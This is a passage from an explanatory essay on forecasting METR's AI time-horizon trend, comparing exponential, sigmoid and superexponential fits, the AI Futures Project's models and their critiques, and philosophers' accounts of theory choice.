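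The assumption that analysts observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to study a trend after it has become long and impressive, which would usually be later in its life than a random moment. The formula would then overestimate how much longer the trend will last.

Alexander supports the argument with examples of people who predicted a sigmoid too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. The World Energy Outlook, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. He chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. His post also includes a counterexample, the airspeed record. Propellers gave way to turbojets and later to ramjets, and each technology improved until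 it reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend until the data showed a plateau would have predicted new records that never came.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same horizons

The best-known challenge to METR's exponential came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a three-parameter logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so they concluded that growth had already begun to slow. They understood METR to have placed the inflection far in the future.

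A logistic reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The horizon at the inflection was therefore between those two, so the ceiling is between about three hours and three hours 40 minutes.

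Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split an AI model's horizon into a base ability, which comes from size and training data, and a reasoning ability, which comes from training the AI model to work through a problem in steps:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. Because the two are multiplied, a rise in reasoning can sustain progress when base ability levels off. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off unless someone found another breakthrough of the same size.

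They proved that a simplified version, a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially before the first inflection, more slowly after each one, and hardly at all after the last. This makes a plateau plausible, but the growth rate in the simplified version can only fall, whereas the rate in METR's data rose in 2024. The fitted model's growth rate can rise because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

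The paper compares five fits by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between the fitted horizon and METR's estimate.

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimized | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | probability of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | squared error in the log of the horizon | 340 |
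| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | probability of the task results | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The single sigmoid's error is about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair. All the errors are measured on the data used to fit the curves, and most of their curves have more parameters than METR's. The fitting procedures also optimized different things, and only the single sigmoid was fitted to the measure in the last column.

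Setting γ₂ to zero turns the model with two exponentials, in the bottom row of the table, into METR's plain exponential. If both had been fitted to the same measure, the larger model would have fit at least as well. Its error is instead more than eight times as large, so the error column can't be used to rank the functional forms.

Ge and colleagues write that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone" and that continued exponential growth is plausible. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted a version under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its stated aim is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and it calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

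### How the error scale can pick the winner

The hyperbolic fit described earlier, which predicted a singularity as early as November 2025, appeared to succeed because the comparison used errors in the horizons themselves. Measuring errors this way also helps the Wharton sigmoid, which predicts that growth will level off.

METR's time horizons range from two seconds for GPT-2 to more than two hours for GPT-5, so measuring errors in minutes again gives the old AI models almost no weight. The table compares METR's estimates for four AI models with two invented curves.

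| | METR's horizon (minutes) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| o1 | 39 | 49 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 171 | 130 |
| Total squared error, minutes | | 1,261 | 98 |
| Total squared error, natural logarithms | | 0.19 | 6.5 |

Curve A is about 25% too high everywhere. Curve B is close for the two newest AI models but ten times too low for GPT-4. Curve B fits better by a factor of 13 if errors are measured in minutes, but curve A fits better by a factor of 34 if they are measured on a logarithmic scale.

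The scale in minutes has some merit, because the newest AI models matter most to a forecast and the oldest were built with different methods. But a fit that ignores the old models must estimate all three sigmoid parameters from the eight models released since September 2024. Those eight points rise almost in a line, so they provide very little information about a ceiling.

The size of METR's measurement errors is a reason to fit the trend in logarithms. The errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so an error of a factor of two is about as likely for a short horizon as for a long one. Minimising squared errors in logarithms therefore gives each AI model about equal weight. Minimising squared errors in minutes would be right if METR's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 were typically off by the same number of minutes, which is hard to believe because GPT-4's horizon is only four minutes.

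### What later AI models did to the sigmoid

The Wharton preprint's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its plot on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. Opus 4.5 and the leading AI models after it all had horizons above the sigmoid's ceiling. The last column uses a ceiling of three hours 20 minutes, the middle of the range calculated above.

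| AI model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 6 h | | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | | 4.8 |

In Lee's comparison, the figure for GPT-5.2 is half that for Opus 4.6. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives about 16 hours for Mythos, which is at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure.

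METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime, which raised some estimates. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it near 4 hours 20 minutes, which is within the interval for Opus 4.5 but below the interval for Opus 4.6. Barry's estimate for Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, is also above the adjusted ceiling. For this reason, Alexander put the Wharton paper first in his list of misidentified sigmoids.

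The original exponential, the simplest curve, gave a better forecast than the sigmoid, but it was still too low. Doubling every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, which was already above METR's long-run trend, gives only about five hours for February 2026, and Opus 4.6 had more than twice that.

The model with separate base and reasoning abilities has had no comparable test. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off, but METR's plot ended in May. Later evidence varies with what is measured. METR's study of Anthropic found no convincing sign of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were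 still improving exponentially, but AI models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is evidence against extending the exponential from benchmark tasks to research work, but it doesn't show that the benchmark trend itself has slowed.

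### The exponential is an assumption too

The exponential makes a strong assumption about the ceiling, although people who favour it often present it as the choice that assumes least. An exponential is a logistic whose ceiling, K, is infinite, so dropping K from the formula sets it to infinity. The data support that value no better than a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

Forster and Sober's argument does not single out the exponential either. It penalizes adjustable parameters, and a logistic has two, the same as the exponential, if the analyst fixes its ceiling at 1,000 hours before looking at the data. If the two curves fit equally well, the AIC would score them the same. A forecaster might still reasonably prefer the exponential because any particular ceiling looks arbitrary, but the reason would be ignorance about the ceiling, not overfitting.

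Which trend is simplest also depends on the scale. An exponential is a straight line only when the analyst plots the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, but they found that equal steps in log time are not equal steps in difficulty. An analyst who plotted difficulty instead would therefore call a different curve the simplest.

The exponential is sure to fail at some point, at least as a literal description. With a doubling every 131 days, a 12-hour horizon becomes about 1.5 million working years in a decade. Few forecasters believe that figure, or that METR could measure it. Forecasters use the exponential as a local approximation, much as an engineer treats a spring as linear for small stretches. This is reasonable for a forecast of next year, which needs no theory of where the approximation breaks down, but a forecast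 for 2032 assumes that it holds until then. Marcus objects to the panic over the METR chart partly on this ground, writing that "we don't know that the curves will keep going".

The rule's safeguard is that the data can overturn the default. So far this has happened only when growth sped up, in 2024. Forecasters then kept the exponential but made it steeper, fitting the new trend to fewer AI models than the old one. A slowdown would be harder to detect in time. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the logistic in the earlier example is only 1.6% below the exponential when it reaches 16 hours, so METR's current tasks would not reveal the slowdown. To detect it, analysts would need reliable measurements of horizons of 200 to 300 hours, and by then the exponential would be only five to nine months from predicting twice the true horizon.

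## Choosing the curve that a causal account supports

Held-out tests and the simplicity rule use only the data. Some analysts prefer to choose the functional form that follows from what is known about the process that produced the data. For example, a straight line may fit the first few benchmark scores perfectly, but a rising line eventually passes 100%. An analyst who knows that the scores are percentages can therefore reject it for long forecasts without waiting for more results. Such knowledge is most useful for these forecasts because no held-out results exist to test them.

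For time horizons, however, analysts have proposed mechanisms that point in opposite directions. Ge and colleagues split ability into base and reasoning components, which leads to a plateau. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario AI 2027 in 2025, argues that horizons will grow superexponentially and eventually without limit. It has published its reasons, equations and several revisions, so readers can see how much of each forecast came from the mechanism.

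### Why doublings might get easier

The group's main argument relies on METR measuring task length in human working time. An AI system that could do every task a person can do, reliably enough, would therefore have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it started to fail. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such a system will exist one day, the trend has to become superexponential before then.

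A LessWrong contributor raised an objection to this argument that can be put in a formula. Suppose an AI model makes an error it cannot recover from at a constant rate of ε per hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−εt), so its 80% horizon is

h = 0.223 / ε

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If developers halve the error rate every four months, the horizon grows exponentially for as long as they continue, and it becomes infinite only if the error rate reaches zero.

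Whether that objection holds depends on how many errors an AI model can notice and repair. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, imagined a human coder sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, which is enough for an 80% horizon at any length. This works only when the attempts are independent and the coder can tell which of them succeeded, and many tasks have no clear test of success. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar case for software tasks that do have one. It argues that AI models can keep finding and fixing their mistakes on these tasks, and that progress on them is already well into the superexponential phase.

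The forecasters also argue that doubling the length of an already long task requires few new skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, of which there are many unrelated kinds, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting up work and catching mistakes. Someone who can do those things for one long project can largely do them for another.

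Their last reason is that AI speeds up its own development as AI models take over more of the coding and research. This affects the date of every milestone, whatever the relationship between an AI model's general capability and its horizon.

### The April 2025 curve

The forecast published with AI 2027 turned these reasons into a rule that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, the second takes 0.9 T₀, the third 0.81 T₀, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

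t = T₀ (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − 0.1 t/T₀) / ln 0.9

After n doublings the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Substituting for n gives the curve:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − 0.1 t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln 0.9)

The exponent is about −6.6. When t equals T₀/0.1, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. This is the singularity formula that Moss tried, with q equal to 6.6.

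The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, in January 2029. The table compares it with an exponential with the same start, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Months after the start | Each doubling 10% faster | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
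| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 working years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

After a year the curves differ by about a fifth, which is much less than the uncertainty in one measured horizon.

The date of divergence does not depend on the starting horizon H₀. If H₀ were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still diverge after 45 months, and it would reach a ten-year horizon only eight months later. The choice of target also matters much less. Lifland thought that a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply, would need a ten-year horizon. His fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. Those targets are 28 months apart on the exponential but eight months apart on the faster curve.

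The forecast combined many simulations with randomly drawn parameters. About 45% of them used the superexponential curve, 10% used a curve slower than exponential, and the rest used an exponential. Every simulation also included a speed-up from AI-assisted research, so even the runs labelled exponential accelerated in calendar time.

### titotal's critique and Lifland's replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Lifland posted a brief reply right away and a long one late that year, and the project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

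titotal's central complaint was that "superexponential" describes countless curves and the forecasters had picked one without justifying it. They had also fixed the 10% figure in every simulation, although T₀/0.1 determines when the curve diverges. With 5% the same first doubling would give 90 months instead of 45. Lifland had already allowed the figure to vary in a May update. He later admitted that the group had spent little time comparing other functions and had chosen a simple one.

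titotal then went through the supporting reasons. One was that the delay between training an AI model and releasing it had shrunk, from about seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. titotal pointed out that this argues the other way. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and Grok 3 only one, then the two were really six months further apart than their release dates suggest, and progress between them was slower. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

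The forecasters had also cited the recent trend, which had a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months since 2019. titotal replied that a single change to a faster exponential or a temporary burst would look the same. Lifland accepted that the speed-up was weak evidence and said he relied more on the conceptual arguments.

titotal and Lifland disagreed about long tasks. titotal doubted that going from a week to a year is easier than going from an hour to a week, because AI models learn from examples and the world has far more tutorials for short jobs than records of year-long ones. Lifland tested his own view by estimating how hard each doubling would be before checking what his estimates implied for the curve. This compared the curve only with his own intuition, which implied that it accelerated too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the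 curve because he could not find a better function that was equally simple.

titotal also doubted that horizons could become infinite, because an infinite horizon, read literally, would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The original forecast had mentioned the infinite-horizon argument without endorsing it, for a different reason: METR grades AI models on their absolute success rate, not on whether they beat people. Lifland's later reply did rely on the argument, and he said he should have given superexponential growth more than 45%, although by then he expected full coding automation later than before.

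Lifland answered the nanosecond problem by saying that analysts should tie the doubling time to an AI model's capability, not to the date. If today's horizon were far shorter, today's doubling time would be longer, and the whole curve would move to the right. This is a consistent reading of the mechanism, and it means that the doubling time and the 10%, both chosen for today's AI models, determine the date by themselves.

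The most consequential error was in the speed-up from AI research. Run backwards by titotal, the equations implied that AI made research in 2022 only about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is impossible if AI was helping even slightly. The code interpolated the speed-up geometrically between 1.1 today and 8.5 for a superhuman coder, so the halfway value was √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Correcting this made his median date nine months later. Together with other fixes, many of them from a second critic, it moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

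After the correction, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, and the exponential matched the oldest ones less well. Lifland said the good match was partly luck, because nobody had compared the curve with past data before publication.

A second version of the forecast had a similar gap between its stated method and its numbers. It began by fitting a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks, to estimate when AI models would match the best human. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling at 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already. The simulations did not use the logistic fit. The fit's 80% interval ran from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic entered August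 2025 to November 2026. Lifland defended adjusting a fit by judgement, clarified the write-up, and left RE-Bench out of the next model.

### Six stories for the same points

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's horizons, each with three parameters. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a causal story that an analyst could tell in its favour, and read off when each would reach the forecasters' two targets.

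| Story | Six-week horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the oldest AI models don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's version of the AI 2027 curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Training for agents began a new, faster exponential in 2024 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress has been speeding up gradually since 2019 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
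| The long-run exponential continues, and 2024 was a blip | 2031 | 2035 |
| Recent gains run out, with a ceiling of ten hours | never | never |

titotal did not endorse any of them or think them equally likely. The stories differ mainly in which points they excuse. An analyst can usually explain why the oldest AI models are irrelevant or why the latest ones are a temporary burst, so a mechanism that only explains the points after the fact does little to narrow the set. Lifland liked this part of the critique and agreed that many lines fit the past data. He defended the forecast on other grounds, mainly that a rough explicit model with intuitive parameters is better than intuition alone.

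### How the December 2025 model works

The project replaced the forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. The new model tracks "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert METR's trend from horizon against release date into horizon against effective compute.
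2. Extend that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need.
3. Read off the effective compute at that point.
4. Estimate when a leading company will have that much, given its expected spending, its researchers and the help they get from AI.

The second step determines the shape of the curve through a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. The horizon follows an exponential trend in effective compute when d is 1, a superexponential trend when d is below 1, and a slower-than-exponential trend when d is above 1. The April 2025 curve had d = 0.9, and Lifland's median in the new model was 0.92.

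Doublings at a fixed ratio add up to

(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

times the cost of the first one. Suppose an AI model has an 80% horizon of half an hour and the target is about 130 working years, which is 19 doublings away. The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the forecasters' median at the time, and that effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

| d | Cost of 19 doublings, in first doublings | Cost of an infinite horizon, in first doublings | Years to 130 working years |
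|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 8.6 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 0.92 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | 20 | 5.7 |
| 1.00 | 19 | unlimited | 8.7 |

Changing d from 0.92 to 1 nearly doubles the wait even in this simplified version. In the full model, growth in compute slows down, so a later target takes even longer to reach.

The revision also shows how much the forecast depends on the rest of the mechanism. With median parameters, the new model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in December 2031, almost five years later than the superexponential version of the old model had. The forecasters attributed about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI-assisted research, and about one each to slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments use, and new parameter estimates. In the old model, they had unknowingly assumed that software improvements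 never get harder to find. They wrote that these modelling changes had shifted their views more than new data had.

### What happens when the parameter is one

Several people have published how switching from a superexponential to an exponential trend changes the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reported in the December post that his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Users of the project's website tried other settings, and some looked at the predicted date of superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at almost everything.

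| Who ran it | Milestone | Doublings get easier | Doublings stay equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, old model with median parameters | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| METR, January 2026 | Automated Coder | 2028 | 2050 |
| A LessWrong contributor, website's default settings | Superintelligence | July 2034 | after 2045 |
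| The same contributor, settings chosen to match AI 2027 | Superintelligence | December 2027 | November 2034 |

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum set d to one and got 2042 for the Automated Coder. The dates people get with exponential growth differ so much mostly because they chose different values for the other parameters. At the time, Kokotajlo required a three-year horizon, whereas Lifland's estimate was about 130 years. That difference alone moves the date by two and a half years with a constant 5.5-month doubling time, but by only about eight months with d = 0.92.

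The forecast also depends on the doubling time. Kokotajlo found that an exponential with the recent four-month doubling time would reach the Automated Coder in 2030, only a year later than his superexponential forecast. An analyst who accepts the faster recent trend therefore has much less need of the superexponential argument to forecast an early date.

In its January note on the limits of time horizons, METR called the infinite-horizon argument a good one and agreed that growth would eventually become superexponential, but said forecasters have "little data" on exactly how superexponential it will be. The past trend gives some evidence, because with d = 0.92 the last of the 12 doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would have taken only 40% as long as the first. The doubling time did fall, but a single break in 2024 explains the fall about as well as steady shortening does.

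METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that a forecast should not be so sensitive to this parameter. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and does not use time horizons.

A reader of the December post pointed out a more basic problem, which is that the infinite-horizon argument concerns how horizon responds to capability. It does not show that capability will grow faster, or that AI will begin to replace coders at a lower level of capability. Suppose an analyst expected full coding automation at the capability level where an exponential trend would reach a ten-year horizon. If the trend is superexponential, AI models will reach that horizon earlier, but perhaps only because the same gain in capability lengthens the horizon more at high capability levels. The date of automation should move by the same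 amount only if reaching a ten-year horizon itself makes automation possible. Lifland answered that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace coders. That is plausible for a horizon measured on realistic tasks, but METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions.

### How a growth equation can decide the answer

The idea that AI speeds up its own development seems to need no such assumption about horizons, because the feedback itself should bend the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that the result still depends on the equation chosen for the feedback. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the form that economists usually use:

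dA/dt = k Aʳ

A is the AI's capability and k is a constant. If r is one, capability grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above one, growth is hyperbolic and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Every superexponential curve in this family therefore ends in a singularity, so an analyst who assumes this equation and has evidence of acceleration is also assuming a singularity.

To see what the equation contributes, write the growth rate as any function f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of the time spent on each small gain:

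t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth has a singularity only if this integral is finite. It is finite for A² but infinite for A log A, which produces an exponential of an exponential. That curve eventually grows faster than any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

Data could hardly separate these cases. Suppose f(A) is either A ln A or 1.34 A^1.25, with A starting at 10. As A rises to 1,000, the two growth rates stay within about 9% of each other, and the curves reach 1,000 at times 1.10 and 1.15. The power law becomes infinite at time 1.68, when the other curve is at about 230,000 and still rising smoothly. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though they can provide some evidence. For instance, if monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30%, continuing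 the pattern gives e^(0.05t²), which never becomes infinite. Moss's quadratic curve for ability has the same property.

In a differential equation, improvements also feed back instantly, whereas a real AI system has to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so no singularity is possible, however large the gains are. Suppose computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six more months, with each interval half the previous one. With no minimum, infinitely many doublings occur within four years. With a minimum of three months, only five occur in that time, a 32-fold gain, and speed then keeps growing exponentially, doubling every three months.

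Ord thinks a minimum is very likely, since new chip-making equipment takes decades to develop and a better training method takes months. On this account, progress accelerates for a while, settles into a faster exponential and eventually levels off. That is a good reason to doubt a singularity in AI capability, but it doesn't refute the infinite time horizon. Ord compares METR's measure to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. An AI model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's suite, but it could still lack skills the suite doesn't test, such as learning continually from experience.

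### When a mechanism adds information

A causal mechanism helps analysts choose between curves that fit equally well when it brings in evidence they did not use to fit those curves. For example, the December model used forecasts of chip production and investment, which gave a reason to expect slower growth that METR's horizons alone could not provide. The infinite-horizon argument supports only the direction of the bend, so forecasters had to choose where it starts and how strong it is. Kokotajlo notes that the trend could follow a smooth superexponential curve or jump at some later point, and the argument supports both.

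A mechanism also adds information if it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up as superexponential, because other benchmarks had sped up too and he didn't expect those to go to infinity. He suspected that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, and would soon run short of compute for it. Growth would then fall back towards its long-run rate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that new AI models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and his required horizon from three years to one, and his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The listed changes did not include d. A few months of data were enough to revise the estimated speed of the trend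 but gave little evidence about its curvature.

By August 2026 the forecasters themselves counted the disagreement over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of their method. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) they gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

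The choice of curve matters much less here because so few doublings are needed. If each doubling of uplift took 8% less time than the one before, the wait would be less than three months shorter, compared with about four years shorter for the 19 doublings of the time horizon in the earlier example.

The forecasters also anchored the model to time horizons and to company revenue, and with Kokotajlo's parameters all three methods gave nearly the same date. This made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, because one person chose all the parameters. The forecasters also acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters.

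Estimates of uplift also vary. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who rely on AI were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two medians, an uplift of 4 puts the Automated Coder in late 2027, and 1.04 puts it in the spring of 2030. Researchers can narrow that range now by measuring how much faster engineers work with AI, but to measure d they would need reliable estimates of horizons far longer than METR's tasks allow.

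## Choosing by expert judgement

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had a causal reason to expect doublings of the time horizon to get easier, but they had to decide by intuition how much easier. Analysts who rely on held-out tests or on simplicity make similar decisions, such as which results to hold out or which scale makes a trend simple. Some conclude that no rule can settle the choice between curves that fit equally well, and that the best guide is the judgement of people who know the field well.

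### Duhem and good sense

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a book first published in 1906, the French physicist Duhem argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because to predict anything they have to combine it with many other theories, including those behind their instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one part of the combination is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from the state of the whole patient, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

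Duhem's main example was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, and many physicists thought he had refuted the projectile theory. Duhem replied that Foucault had refuted only the whole system, which included assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles. Physicists who thought it worth the effort could have changed those assumptions and kept the projectiles.

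Each point on METR's chart of time horizons depends on assumptions about the choice of tasks, the time humans need to complete them and the shape of the success curve, so a reader can't tell from a surprising point alone which assumption is wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 landed far above the ceiling of the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues had fitted, a defender of the sigmoid could have blamed any of these assumptions and kept the sigmoid.

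Logic permits this, but Duhem thought that a person could be logical and still unreasonable. A physicist may keep correcting an old theory endlessly, or abandon a good one when a small repair would do. Duhem thought physicists judge such cases by "good sense", which he described as vague, uncertain and not equally clear to everyone at the same time. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, kept repairing the projectile theory for years while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. Biot gave up after Foucault's result, although logic did not force him to. By the same standard, it would be very stubborn to keep the sigmoid, since Opus 4.6 is above the curve's ceiling even after an allowance for METR's new tasks.

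In both cases, though, it became clear which side had good sense only after new data arrived. Duhem expected long quarrels until then, with each camp claiming to have good sense. An analyst choosing a curve for 2032 does not yet have such data.

### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, explained why such quarrels can last even when both camps agree on what a good theory is like. Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, listed five values that scientists share:

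- accuracy, or agreement with existing observations
- consistency, both internal and with other accepted theories
- scope, meaning that the theory explains more than it was designed to explain
- simplicity
- fruitfulness in suggesting new findings

People who accept all five values can still choose differently, because each value is imprecise and the values often conflict. Copernicus needed only one circle for each planet to explain the broad pattern of its motion, whereas Ptolemy needed two. But calculating where a planet would be on a given night, which was the work astronomers actually did, took about the same labour in both systems. Which system was simpler therefore depended on what an astronomer wanted it for. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall.

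Astronomers could not choose by accuracy either, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than 60 years after Copernicus died. Kuhn points out that Kepler would never have improved the system if he had not already preferred it for other reasons. This is a difficulty for analysts who choose curves only by held-out prediction, since in 1550 that rule would have given astronomers no reason to work on the theory that later replaced Ptolemy's.

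Even a clear difference in accuracy may depend on which observations one considers. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which mattered more. Similarly, an analyst of AI trends has to decide whether a curve should fit the whole record since GPT-2 or mainly the last two years.

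Kuhn did not think this made the choice arbitrary. He wrote that when no rule can dictate each scientist's choice, people do well to trust the collective judgement of scientists trained in the field. John Norton, whose account of simplicity appeared earlier, objects in *Epistemic Virtues* that Kuhn never shows that his values lead to the truth. This objection is hard to avoid for forecasts. A historian can be content to say that reasonable people differed over Copernicus, but a forecast that AI will automate coding by 2030 will turn out right or wrong, no matter who found it reasonable.

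### Polanyi and skills that nobody can state

A defender of expert judgement could answer that experts have learned to recognize good theories, even if they cannot say how. The chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, held that there are no firm rules for verifying or refuting a proposed solution to a scientific problem, and that scientists rely on what he called tacit knowing, a skill whose rules they cannot state.

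Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a rider who starts to fall must steer in the direction of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and memorizing it would not help anyone ride. Medical students spend weeks learning to see shapes in X-rays of the lungs, and their teachers cannot put into words what the students eventually see. He also described an experiment in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which ones they were.

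He went on to call scientific intuition "a work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right". This is the best argument for using expert judgement about AI trends. Someone who has trained language models for ten years may suspect that a jump in scores is a one-off gain from a new training method, and may be right, without having a formula for it.

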